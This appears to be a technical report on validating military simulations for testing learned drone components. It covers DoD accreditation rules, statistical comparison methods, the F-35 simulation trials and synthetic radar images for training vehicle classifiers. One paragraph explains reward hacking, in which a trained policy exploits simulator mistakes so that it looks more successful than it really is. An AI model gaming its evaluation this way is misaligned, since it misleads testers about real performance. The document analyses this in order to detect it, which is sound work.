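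The guidebook describes the range only briefly and leaves further information about digital ranges to later editions. The benefit would also depend on contractors using the common framework. A contractor whose software uses a different one would need an adapter, which could introduce errors. Because the range is shared, a radar model that is too favorable would make every drone tested there look better than it is, and comparing the drones with one another would not expose the mistake.

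### What digital engineering adds

The test cycle works only if everybody knows which version of which model produced a result. Digital engineering is useful here mainly because it tracks this. The Department of Defense's *Digital Engineering* (2023), Instruction 5000.97, requires digital engineering for programmes that started after 21 December 2023, unless the responsible official grants an exception. Older programmes may adopt it where practical and affordable.

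Suppose engineers add a fuel tank under the wing in March, which increases drag. With version control, the testers can see that February's 14.4 million runs used a model of the aircraft without the tank, and decide which to repeat. If the air force shortens the time limit for an intercept from eight minutes to six, traceable requirements let the testers trace that limit to the scenarios, scoring rules and results that depend on it. If the logs are complete, they may only need to rescore the old runs.

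A digital twin can represent the condition of one particular aircraft, such as its worn engine and actual weight. Testers can find errors in the platform model by using the twin to predict a flight and comparing the prediction with what happened. But the twin contains no information about how an enemy pilot will react, and its accuracy is limited by the data used to update it.

The shared models and data are officially called the "authoritative source of truth", which means that everyone should refer to the same version, not that the version is necessarily correct. If it sets drag too low, the designers, the developers who train the policy and the testers will all work with the same mistake. The instruction separately requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit their models for the intended use.

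Practice also lags behind the policy. Pentagon officials said in a 2024 presentation for NTSA, a trade association for training and simulation, that the armed services did not plan, develop or use models consistently, and that they lacked models of cyber operations and space. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the Pentagon's testing policies in December 2025 and found that, for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending, they largely left out leading practices such as iterative testing and digital twins. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

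### When contractors withhold software

Testers can run the exact software in a simulation only if they have it. The Department of Defense names limited access to intellectual property, including a system's interface documents, as an obstacle. Contractors have reason to withhold a trained policy, since it may be their most valuable product and a competitor with a copy would save years of work.

If a contractor refuses, the government can ask it to run the tests in its own simulation, but the evaluation is then no longer independent. Alternatively, the contractor can supply a sealed program that testers can run but not inspect. This is often good enough for large batches if the licence allows 2,000 copies and the program can read a simulated clock. It is less useful for explaining failures, because the log will contain only the policy's inputs and outputs.

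The remaining option is to imitate the policy with a cognitive model, which is risky even if the imitation is very good. If the model makes the same choice as the real policy in 99.99% of decisions and its deviations are independent, the chance that it matches the policy throughout a 12,000-decision mission is 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 30%. Many deviations will be harmless, but one different turn early in an intercept can change everything that follows. The testers would then have millions of results that describe the imitation rather than the policy they intend to fly.

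Access is much easier to settle before the contract is signed. *Digital Engineering* requires programme managers to list digital models and data sets among the deliverables and to secure suitable rights to them. However, *The Pentagon is pushing for speed*, Briefly's news summary of GAO's findings, reports that the contract for the T-7A training aircraft did not require a complete digital model, and that testers did not get test data in time. The Department of Defense also favours open architectures with government-owned interfaces and built-in connections for recording what happens inside the software. These could give testers much of what they need without the source code, although the department concedes that open designs may help an adversary understand the system.

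## How the simulation itself is validated

Before testers can rely on simulated results, engineers have to compare the simulation's output with real-world measurements and determine whether the differences matter for the intended use. Three U.S. Department of Defense documents set out the procedure. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* applies to all simulations that support the department's decisions, and *DoD Manual 5000.102* adds rules for simulations whose results replace required live data in operational tests. The *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) explains the statistical methods but does not require any of them.

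### From intended use to accreditation

Before a test team uses its simulation to estimate how often the interceptor's radar detects an opponent, it writes a statement of intended use. The Department of Defense expects this statement to specify the class of problem (a decision to field the radar, for example), how the team will run the simulation, and what kind of output it will rely on. *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes an imaginary "Big Weapon Model". Testers may use it to estimate how far a weapon misses its target, but it contains no enemy countermeasures. The accreditation should state this limit so that nobody later cites the model as evidence that the weapon can cope with decoys.

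The team then picks the outputs to compare with live data. The guidebook recommends specific measures that strongly affect the mission, such as the range at which the radar detects a target. Mission success is usually a bad choice, because a few live missions give only a very rough estimate of it. The team also lists the conditions that may change the result, including any that the simulation leaves out.

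Before comparing simulated results with real ones, the team has to decide how large a difference it can accept. The Department of Defense puts this step first, which makes it harder to choose a convenient tolerance after seeing the results. The tolerance should depend on the decision the simulation will inform. If the radar has to detect 75% of targets and the simulation predicts 90%, the radar would still pass if the prediction were 5 percentage points too high, but not if it were 20 points too high.

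Specialists use the term "referent" for the standard a simulation is compared against, which need not be a live trial. One scoring method in the guidebook ranks referents on nine levels of authority, from expert judgement at the bottom, through laboratory and prototype tests, to real operations at the top. A simulation checked only against expert judgement can score no higher than 1 out of 9, however closely the two agree.

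The manual forbids testers to validate a simulation with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. Suppose the engineers have 20 live passes against a target and adjust the noise in the simulated radar until it reproduces them. The match between the simulated and live passes then shows only that the adjustment worked. They could adjust the noise using ten passes and check the result against the other ten, but ten passes are very little evidence.

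Once engineers have also verified the code, the team reports the differences and their uncertainty to the accreditation authority, which for operational tests is the operational test agency. In programmes that DOT&E oversees, the agency must decide whether to accredit the simulation before the runs whose results count towards the test, unless DOT&E approves a waiver. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Using the same simulation for another purpose requires a new accreditation, although the team can reuse much of the earlier evidence.

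### What 16 detections out of 20 can show

Suppose the radar detects the target on 16 of 20 live passes, or 80%, while the simulation predicts 90%. The simulation may be too optimistic, but with only 20 passes the difference could also be due to chance. The team therefore needs to work out which true detection rates are compatible with the live result.

It can calculate an exact 95% interval. The lower end is the rate p at which the radar would make 16 or more detections only 2.5% of the time:

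Σ (k = 16 to 20) C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 passes succeed. The upper end is the rate at which 16 or fewer detections would be equally rare. The interval runs from about 56% to about 94%.

The predicted 90% lies inside this interval, so the trial does not refute the simulation. If the true detection rate were 90%, the radar would still make 16 or fewer detections in about 13% of such trials. But the trial does not strongly support the simulation either, because a simulation that predicted 60% would also have passed. The 90% prediction could be as much as 34 percentage points too high or 4 points too low.

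The manual tells testers to calculate in advance how many trials they need. If the true rate is 80%, flying 20 passes gives the team only about a 20% chance of showing that the prediction of 90% is wrong. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 86 passes.

Most of the tests in the guidebook begin by assuming that the simulation and the live data agree. They reject this only if the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, is low (usually below 0.05). Fisher's exact test does this for successes and failures. If the simulation has a successes and b failures, the live trials have c and d, and n is the total, the probability of a particular set of counts, given the same row and column totals, is

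(a + b)! (c + d)! (a + c)! (b + d)! / (a! b! c! d! n!)

The p-value adds up this probability for the observed counts and for all others that are no more likely. In the guidebook's example, 8 of 22 simulated runs and 1 of 4 live runs succeed, which gives a p-value of 1. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the test could hardly have shown the simulation to be too optimistic. Even if all four live runs had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.28.

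A programme can therefore make its simulation more likely to pass by flying fewer live tests. The guidebook acknowledges that tests of this kind cannot prove agreement. It also mentions equivalence tests, which assume that the simulation and the live data disagree and require the team to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. This seems the better default for a fielding decision, but it is expensive because it needs many live tests. Even if the live rate came out at exactly 90%, the team would need to fly roughly 140 passes to narrow the interval to 5 points on either side.

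### Comparing averages and whole distributions

Detection range is a measurement rather than a success or a failure, so each pass provides more information. To compare the average ranges, the team can use a t-test. With averages x̄ₘ for the simulation and x̄ᵣ for the real passes, standard deviations sₘ and sᵣ, and Nₘ and Nᵣ passes, the test statistic is

T = (x̄ₘ − x̄ᵣ) / √(sₘ²/Nₘ + sᵣ²/Nᵣ)

Suppose 1,000 simulated passes give an average of 42 kilometres with a standard deviation of 4, and 20 live passes give 39 kilometres with a standard deviation of 5. The t statistic is about 2.7, above the critical value of about 2.1, so the difference is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 kilometres. If the team had set its tolerance at 6 kilometres, the simulation would be acceptable despite this difference. In the detection example, by contrast,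 the test on 20 passes found no significant difference, but that result did not show that the simulation was acceptable.

Equal averages can hide different behaviour. If the real radar detects half its targets at about 20 kilometres and the other half at about 60, a simulation that always predicts 40 gets the average right and every pass wrong. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. Let F(x) be the share of passes with a detection range of at most x. The test measures the largest gap between the simulated and the live curves:

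D = max |Fₘ(x) − Fᵣ(x)|

For large samples, with m simulated and n live passes, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.358 √((m + n)/(mn)). This formula gives a threshold of about 0.31 for 1,000 simulated and 20 live passes. Increasing the simulated passes to a million would lower the threshold only to about 0.30, because there would still be only 20 live passes.

Each of these tests covers one set of conditions. If the team runs k independent tests in different conditions, it can combine their p-values:

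χ² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

Fisher's method combines the p-values from k independent tests by summing their natural logarithms, multiplying the sum by −2, and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Five tests with p-values of 0.10 would each be unremarkable alone, but their combined p-value is about 0.01. The team should still look at the conditions separately, and DOT&E lists averaging across them as a common pitfall. A simulation that is ten points too high in clear air and ten points too low in rain may be right on average despite being wrong in both conditions.

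### Pairing live and simulated runs

To find out where a simulation goes wrong, the team can plan the live and simulated tests together. It picks a few conditions for the live passes, varies them systematically, and runs the simulation in the same conditions. Suppose it varies the target's altitude x, on a scale from −1 for the lowest to +1 for the highest. It can then fit one equation to all the results:

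y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂s + β₃xs + ε

Here y is the detection range, s is 0 for a live pass and 1 for a simulated one, and ε is random variation. The simulation's error at altitude x is β₂ + β₃x. If β₂ is 1 kilometre and β₃ is 2, the simulated range is 1 kilometre too short at the lowest altitude and 3 kilometres too long at the highest. Engineers would then look for a cause that depends on altitude, such as radar echoes from the ground.

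Simulated runs usually far outnumber live ones, which can make it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the simulation or from the conditions. One remedy in the guidebook is to draw a small random sample of the simulated runs, fit the equation to that sample and the live data, and repeat this many times.

The fitted equation also predicts results in conditions that nobody has tested, and the team has to choose how to express the uncertainty in those predictions. In an invented example from the guidebook, a missile-warning system must hand over a threat within 500 milliseconds. The upper 95% limit for the average handover time exceeded 500 milliseconds in two test conditions. The limit for a single future handover exceeded it in three, and the limit meant to cover 99% of handovers exceeded it in four. A pilot who needs nearly every handover to be on time should ask for the limit meant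 to cover 99% of them.

### Surrogate models between live points

A straight-line fit may be too simple for a simulation with many inputs, and running the full simulation in every condition may take too long. Engineers can instead build a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. They spread runs of the simulation across the range of conditions, with at least ten runs per input as a rule of thumb, and fit the surrogate to the results.

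If the simulation has no random variation and its output is a continuous number, the guidebook recommends a Gaussian process. This method assumes that similar conditions produce similar results. A common formula for the similarity of two conditions at distance r is

K(r) = τ² e^(−r²/λ)

where τ describes how much the results vary overall and λ how far the similarity reaches. If engineers have one known result, the variance of a prediction at distance r from it is

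τ² (1 − e^(−2r²/λ))

Suppose τ is 5 kilometres of detection range, r is the difference in altitude in kilometres, and λ is 8. The prediction has a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilometres when the altitude differs from that of the known result by one kilometre. When it differs by four, the standard deviation is about 5 kilometres, so the known result hardly improves the prediction.

A surrogate fitted to simulated runs predicts only what the simulation would output. To learn about the real radar, engineers can fit the surrogate to the differences between paired live and simulated results, with an extra term for measurement noise. Its predictions then show how uncertain the simulation's error is between the live points, and the most uncertain condition is a good candidate for the next flight. But engineers have to estimate λ from the same sparse data, and if they set it too high, the intervals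 will be too narrow.

Assuming smoothness is reasonable for most radar physics but much less so for a learned component, whose output may jump between two live test points even when the results at both look acceptable.

### Why learned components change the task

Engineers traditionally judge a simulated sensor by how closely its output resembles the real sensor's, but a neural network may react strongly to differences they would consider negligible. For example, a detector might read 10,000 radar returns, multiply each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, add the results, and report a target if the total exceeds 5. If each simulated return is off by 0.01, the errors would look equally small on an engineer's plot whatever their signs, but their effect on the total depends on those signs. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by only about 0.1 (√10,000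 × 0.1 × 0.01). If they match the signs of the weights, the total changes by 10, which is enough to cause a false detection or, with the signs reversed, a missed target.

Real networks are more complicated, but they do this kind of arithmetic many times. A simulator's errors are also rarely random, since the same simplified equation produces all the returns. Synthetic images pose the same problem for classifiers.

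Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the simulator's mistakes, adds to the problem. Suppose the training algorithm can choose among 1,000 tactics, each of which would succeed in 70% of real intercepts. The simulator's estimate for each tactic has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A validation team that checks tactics at random will find no bias. But the algorithm picks the tactic with the highest simulated score, and the largest of 1,000 errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations, or 10 percentage points. The policy will therefore appear to succeed in about 80% of intercepts when its real success rate is 70%. Searching more tactics makes the overestimate larger.

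The simulator therefore needs to be checked again after training, in the situations the trained policy gets into. This check should determine whether the component responds similarly in simulation and in the real world. The simulation's resemblance to reality matters only as far as it affects that response, so an engineer can't reliably judge by appearance whether the simulation will pass.

For a detector, the team can reconstruct each live pass in the simulation and compare the two outputs pass by pass. Comparing only the overall detection rates is not enough, because if the detector finds the target in 80 of 100 live passes and in 80 of the simulated ones, it may have missed a different 20 each time. The two outputs would then agree on only 60 passes.

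A policy is harder to compare because each action changes what it observes next. The team can start by giving the policy observations recorded in flight and simulated observations for the same moments, then checking whether it outputs the same commands for both. This isolates errors in the sensor model but cannot show how small differences build up over a whole mission. To test that, the policy has to fly complete missions in both real aircraft and the simulation. A real flight and a simulated one will seldom match second by second even if the simulation is good, so the team has to compare many flights, for example by how close the aircraft came to each other. According to the Department of Defense, there appears to be no consensus on the best way to compare live and simulated results that unfold over time. The guidebook advises against reducing each flight to summary figures, because they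 don't show how the flight unfolded.

A simulation validated for one version of a component may not be valid for the next, because a retrained network may rely on different details of the input. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* requires the records to identify the version of the simulation and its data. It would make sense to record a learned component's version too, and to repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining.

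### Extrapolation beyond live data

Testers most want a simulation for conditions they cannot fly in, because they do not own the missiles, the battle is too large to stage, or the situation could kill the crew. For the same reasons, they have the least live data for these conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.102* allows these uses but tells testers to plan live trials that minimize how far the simulation must extrapolate. Where no live data exist, the Department of Defense suggests comparing the simulation with a more detailed one, checking how strongly its output depends on each input, or asking experts to review it. The department adds that the lack of data may prevent the simulation from being accredited for those conditions.

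Werner (2023), in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, is more optimistic. Werner, then DOT&E's chief scientist, argues that well-established physical laws and a limited number of live tests can together support credible predictions for untested conditions. NASA engineers, for example, test small model aircraft in a wind tunnel and use a simulation of airflow to scale the results up to full size. American nuclear scientists have assessed the country's weapons for nearly three decades without a nuclear explosion by checking simulations against other experiments and the records of old underground tests.

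These examples are persuasive because the same physics applies inside and outside the tested conditions. No comparable law governs the decisions of an enemy pilot or a trained policy. The argument therefore supports extrapolating the platform model and much of the sensor model, but it gives little support for extrapolating the opponent's behaviour or the policy's response to it. Werner also concedes that combat may prove the models wrong despite all this work, and notes that Newton's laws stood for about two centuries before physicists saw them fail near the speed of light.

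Testers can at least report what they do not know. Suppose intelligence analysts estimate that an enemy radar's range is between 80 and 120 kilometres. In simulation, the policy succeeds in 95% of missions at 80 kilometres, and its success rate falls steadily to 60% at 120. The guidebook recommends keeping this lack of knowledge separate from random variation, so the team should report a success rate between 60% and 95%. A single average of about 78% would imply that somebody knows how likely each radar range is. Better intelligence about the radar might narrow the interval of success rates, but more simulation runs would not.

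### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment, built for operational tests of the F-35 fighter, shows how long validation can take even when a pilot rather than a learned policy makes the decisions. Testers needed it because the open-air ranges lacked modern enemy systems to test the aircraft against. The programme needed 64 simulated combat trials to complete initial operational testing.

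In 2015, the F-35 programme office took over management of the simulation from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. DOT&E reported several delays after that, while the team still had to compare the simulation, in parts and as a whole, with F-35 flight data. The trials were originally due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. In its report for 2022, DOT&E considered even a finish by the end of August 2023 at risk, because engineers might find more faults and accreditation might take longer. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the team completed the trials on 21 September 2023, after Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 aircraft.

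The programme's executive committee had accredited the simulation, with limitations, on 1 September. According to DOT&E's annual assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the simulation still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements. These affected the simulated battlespace and the models of the F-35, threats and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the measures to compensate for them and judged that the trials would be adequate. Eleven trials covered defence against enemy aircraft, 22 covered defence against cruise missiles, and the other 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

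The trials allowed DOT&E to finish assessing whether the F-35 was effective, suitable for service and able to survive in combat. The office published its report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, according to a later DOT&E account. The report is classified, so outsiders cannot see how the F-35 performed or how closely the simulation matched the flight data. But the number of trials limits what they could show about rare failures. Even 64 independent successes would support only the claim that the probability of failure is below about 5%. For defence against aircraft, 11 successes would support only a limit of about 24%.

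DOT&E told Congress that the assessment covered an aircraft configuration called Block 3F. For the newer Block 4, the simulation needs updated models of the aircraft, its weapons and enemy ground defences, and the 65 deficiencies must be fixed. Licensing problems with the aircraft model have contributed to the delay. DOT&E relied on open-air tests to assess the effectiveness of early Block 4 software.

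## Testing learned perception with synthetic sensor data

The F-35 trials put human pilots into simulated combat, but testing a learned perception component, such as the vehicle classifier, requires a simulation that produces sensor images. The classifier should succeed and fail on these images much as it would on real ones. The best public evidence on whether it does comes from radar, because the US Air Force has released real and simulated radar images of the same military vehicles.

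The images come from synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes into one picture, as if a much longer antenna had received them. "Synthetic" refers to this imaginary antenna, so engineers call the real images "measured" to avoid confusion. The radar works at night and through cloud, but a tank appears only as a patch of bright points. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software identifies which vehicle produced the patch.

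### How engineers make synthetic images

Engineers start with a 3D computer model of the vehicle. It is usually cleaner than the real thing. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an account by the makers of the main public collection, lists dents, dirt and manufacturing variations among the details that such models omit. Small errors in shape matter for radar because echoes from different surfaces interfere. Suppose two surfaces in the same pixel return equally strong echoes, and one is a distance d farther from the radar. Compared with a single echo, the combined echo has the amplitude

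A = 2 |cos(2πd/λ)|

where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, increasing d from zero to 0.75 centimetres reduces A from 2 to 0. A hatch in slightly the wrong position can therefore erase a bright point, although the same error would hardly show in a photograph.

Each surface then needs a material. For radar this determines how strongly the surface reflects, and for visible light its colour and gloss. An infrared simulation also needs the surface's temperature, because a thermal camera mostly records heat that objects emit. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates, per square metre,

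M = εσT⁴

where ε is the material's emissivity and σ is a physical constant. If engineers give armour at 27°C an emissivity of 0.95 when the true value is 0.90, it will radiate about 6% too much, as if it were four degrees warmer. The temperature itself depends on the sun, the wind and how long ago the engine ran, so engineers have to model these too.

The simulator next calculates how waves travel between the surfaces. Exact solutions for radar take too long to compute for thousands of images, so engineers use approximations that treat the waves largely as rays and may leave out effects such as bending around edges. Programs that render visible light usually limit how many reflections they follow.

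The background is often the crudest part of a simulated image. SAMPLE's simulated ground is flat, with a statistically rough surface and nothing on it, while real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several kinds of soil. The ground also changes the image of the vehicle, because some radar waves bounce between the hull and the soil before returning to the sensor.

Finally, a sensor model adds blur and noise. To save time, some radar simulators calculate the echoes only once, from the middle of the aircraft's path, instead of for each of hundreds or thousands of pulses. As a result, they don't reproduce the gradual movement of shadows during the pass. Camera models also simplify the lens, motion blur and image compression.

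### Measured and simulated images of the same vehicles

The measured images come from MSTAR, a public dataset more than 20 years old. In its standard experiment, developers train a classifier on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and test it on 3,203 more. The radar was angled 17° below horizontal for the training images and 15° for the test images.

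The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019. It pairs 1,345 measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated images at the same angles, according to *IRASNet* (2024). Its makers used photographs from the flights that collected the measured images to position each vehicle model's doors, hatches and equipment correctly, and they simulated the radar with the same settings.

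Even so, the measured and synthetic images differ. The makers' networks were nearly perfect when trained and tested on measured images, but accuracy dropped sharply when they trained a network only on synthetic images and tested it on measured ones. When the makers fed both kinds of image into a network trained on measured images, its internal outputs were close together for most images of the same vehicle, but the measured and synthetic ones formed partly separate groups. The background probably contributes to this. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out that SAMPLE's uniform ground differs noticeably from real ground in graininess and brightness.

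SAMPLE is also an unusually easy case. Its views cover only 70° of the full circle and leave out those from directly in front, behind and the side. Its makers also shifted the measured images to line up the vehicles with their synthetic counterparts. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) objects that this requires knowing which vehicle is in the picture, which is what the classifier is supposed to find out. In one of the two experiments in *IRASNet*, the synthetic training images and the measured test images cover the same angles, so the classifier may train on the synthetic counterparts of its test images.

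### Training on synthetic images

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers only on SAMPLE's synthetic images, combining several techniques to help networks cope with unfamiliar data. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, report that this approach reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured images, but only 66% in a slightly less favourable setting.

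Camus and colleagues, of the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry, attempted a harder task. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet, one for each of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, without adjusting them to match the test images. They simulated each vehicle from all sides in half-degree steps at three downward angles, producing 21,600 images, and tested the classifiers on the measured MSTAR images.

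The comparison used two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM searches the vehicle model for simple shapes that dominate radar images, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa traces rays through up to five bounces. The vehicle models, materials and training method were the same, so the difference in accuracy came from how the simulators calculated the echoes.

A later study by Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, again used Salsa but varied the ground. The table gives both studies' results on measured images.

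| Synthetic training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9% |
| Salsa, no echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat smooth ground | 79.4% |
| Salsa, one rough ground (nine versions) | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| Salsa, all nine rough grounds mixed | 86.5% |

Modelling the ground made more difference than switching simulators. Combining the simulators raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, or about 50 of the 3,203 test images. Averaging the outputs of five classifiers trained on the mixed grounds raised accuracy slightly, to 87%. In the 2025 study, the classifier trained on both simulators mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the older T-62, a tank of similar size. The team got similar results with other vehicles and another radar, in a trial where the people who made the synthetic images and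 trained the classifiers had never seen the test data.

The experiments also show that an engineer can judge little about the quality of synthetic images by eye. The 2025 team found its synthetic images hard to tell from measured ones, but a classifier trained on MOCEM's images still had a 19% error rate. In 2026 the team had Salsa trace fewer rays, spaced about 3 centimetres apart instead of 1. The vehicles looked almost the same, but accuracy fell from 85% to 81.5%.

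### Domain randomisation

Both studies used domain randomisation to train their classifiers, which means varying the simulated conditions widely in the hope that real conditions fall within the range. On each pass through the data, the training program chose a new resolution, background brightness, noise level and vehicle position for every image. The 2025 version also deleted some of the brightest points at random, since a real vehicle may not show all of them. Mixing the nine grounds extended the randomisation, as the program picked one at random each time it used an image.

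The team added adversarial training, which looks for small changes that make the classifier do worse. If x is an image and L is the training error, the altered image is

x′ = x + η sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the classifier's error L changes with the brightness of each pixel in the image x. The program brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount η, whichever increases the error. Training on these altered images makes the classifier depend less on fine details that a simulator may render inaccurately.

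Randomisation covers only the factors that somebody thought of and could model. Camus and colleagues, for example, left varying turret positions and removable fuel tanks for future work. A classifier trained on their images might therefore do worse against a T-72 with its turret turned sideways, and adding more noise to the training images would not necessarily help.

### Why a good training set can be a poor test

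Synthetic training images only need to produce features that also work on measured images, so they can be harder than real images or contain absurd combinations of noise and terrain. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of its heavily randomised training images right but 90% of measured images. The synthetic images were useful for training, but testing on them would underestimate the classifier's accuracy on measured images by 20 percentage points. A randomised test set also contains whatever mix of conditions the program happened to draw, which is unlikely to match the mix in service.

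More often the test is too easy, because the classifier adapted to the simulator's mistakes during training. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), based on an extended version of SAMPLE, used synthetic images only for training because they would be too familiar to serve as test data.

In a 2026 study by Camus and colleagues, a synthetic test predicted about half as many errors as the classifiers made on measured images. The team made synthetic counterparts of the 3,203 measured test images, using new random grounds, and altered them adversarially to imitate the reality gap. The classifiers trained on mixed grounds averaged 93.6% accuracy on the synthetic images and about 87% on the measured ones, which amounts to about 205 and 416 errors. The synthetic test used the same simulator as the training data and apparently the same vehicle models, which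 would explain why even the adversarial changes did not make it hard enough.

### Whether the same images fail

As with the detector's live and simulated passes, equal success rates can hide different failures. Suppose testers have 1,000 measured images and a synthetic counterpart of each, and the classifier gets 900 of each kind right:

| | Right on synthetic image | Wrong on synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
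| Right on measured image | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong on measured image | 90 | 10 |

Both tests give an accuracy of 90%, and their results agree for 820 of the 1,000 pairs. But the synthetic test reproduced only 10 of the 100 real failures, no more than a random choice of 100 images would on average. Engineers who used the synthetic test to improve the classifier would miss 90 real failures and spend most of their time on 90 others that do not occur with measured images.

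Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.82, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is zero. If the synthetic test had reproduced 80 of the 100 failures at the same overall accuracy, the results would have agreed for 960 pairs and kappa would have been 0.78.

Testers should not expect a classifier to always give the same result on a measured image and its synthetic counterpart, because even two measured images of the same vehicle may give different results. They should find out how often measured images disagree with each other and use that rate as a benchmark. They should also check that the wrong answers match. If the classifier calls a T-72 a T-62 in the measured image but a truck in the synthetic one, both answers are wrong, but the errors probably have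 different causes.

The precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the number of real failures. SAMPLE's usual test set has 539 pairs, and a classifier with 95% accuracy would fail on about 27 of the measured images. If the synthetic images reproduced half of those failures, the 95% margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. With the 416 failures in the larger test, it would be about 5 points. The true margins are somewhat wider because images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are not independent.

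*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024), a study of images for testing driving systems, formalises the comparison between a network's outputs on real images and on their synthetic counterparts. In one example, a network detects a car in the real image but misses it in the synthetic one, so the synthetic test shows a safety problem that does not exist. The best settings for the image generator also differed between networks. Defence testers could use the same method, but they would have to repeat it for each classifier rather than approve a generator once for all.

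A classifier may give the same answer for a real image and a synthetic one but rely on different features in each. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposes accepting a synthetic image for virtual testing only if a real image of the same scenario looks similar, produces a similar output, and leads the network to rely on similar features. Engineers can set the tolerances by measuring how much matched real images differ.

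Measured radar images can be misleading too. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) found that classifiers use the ground around a vehicle as a shortcut, both on MSTAR and on another dataset. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not eliminate the shortcut. With the vehicles removed from the images, the radar-pretrained network was 4 to 6 points more accurate than a network pretrained on photographs. If such a classifier does worse on synthetic images with neutral ground, the simulator is not necessarily at fault, because the classifier may have lost a background cue that it would also lose at a new location.

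### Whether performance falls in the same way

Testers cannot make measured counterparts for every condition, so they also need to know whether synthetic images show the right trends. Suppose they test the drone's camera classifier at three distances, with equal numbers of images at each:

| Distance | Measured images | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| 2 km | 90% | 85% | 85% |
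| 3 km | 70% | 65% | 82% |

Simulator A is the better basis for a decision, even though its average is 5 points too low and simulator B's is exactly right, at 85%. If the unit needs 80% accuracy, the drone has to come closer than 3 kilometres. A's results correctly show this, while B's results would lead testers to conclude that 3 kilometres is close enough. Testers could repeat the comparison for viewing angle, rain or dust. SAMPLE is of little use for comparing viewing angles, because its downward angles range only from 14° to 17°.

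The ground experiments allow a rough comparison between synthetic and measured results. Classifiers trained on one ground lost an average of 3.7 points when tested on synthetic images with a different ground. On measured images, the best single training ground resembled moderately rough bare soil. If this was the closest match to the real field, training on one of the other eight rough grounds lowered performance by only about 1.7 points on average. The synthetic test would then have correctly shown that a mismatch does harm, but overstated the loss by a factor of about two.

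### Generated images and shared generators

Engineers can train a generative network to produce an image instead of calculating it from physics. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture that follows a text description or an outline.

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) applied this to visible-light images. The researchers collected 959 real photographs of 15 types of military vehicle from the web and set aside 449 for the final test. They trained detectors using either 8 or 24 real photographs per type, images from diffusion models, and images from 3D simulation. In one variant, outlines from the 3D simulation guided the diffusion model. Generated images improved detection, but this is again a result about training and does not show that the detector would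 fail on the same vehicles in generated images as in real photographs. Some types had only 21 test photographs, so a single error changed the result for that type by almost 5 percentage points.

For radar, engineers have used generative networks to make simulated images look more like measured ones. Camus and colleagues cite results of almost 95% for this approach, but it needs measured images for training. Camus found in an earlier study that it did not work for vehicle types missing from the training images, which are often the types for which a force most needs synthetic data.

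Other generators fill in missing viewing angles. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) trained its generator on 1,546 real radar images of four types of aircraft, taken every 20° around a full circle, to produce images every 5°. Three quarters of the required angles were therefore absent from the training data. If a wing reflects strongly only within a few degrees of one of those missing angles, the generator may well omit the reflection, and a test on its images would not show how the classifier responds to it.

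The risk of overestimating a classifier's accuracy is greatest when one generator supplies both the training and the test images. Suppose the generator always draws the T-72's gun barrel slightly too thick. The classifier may learn to recognise the tank by its thick barrel and score, say, 98% on new images from the same generator but only 75% on real ones.

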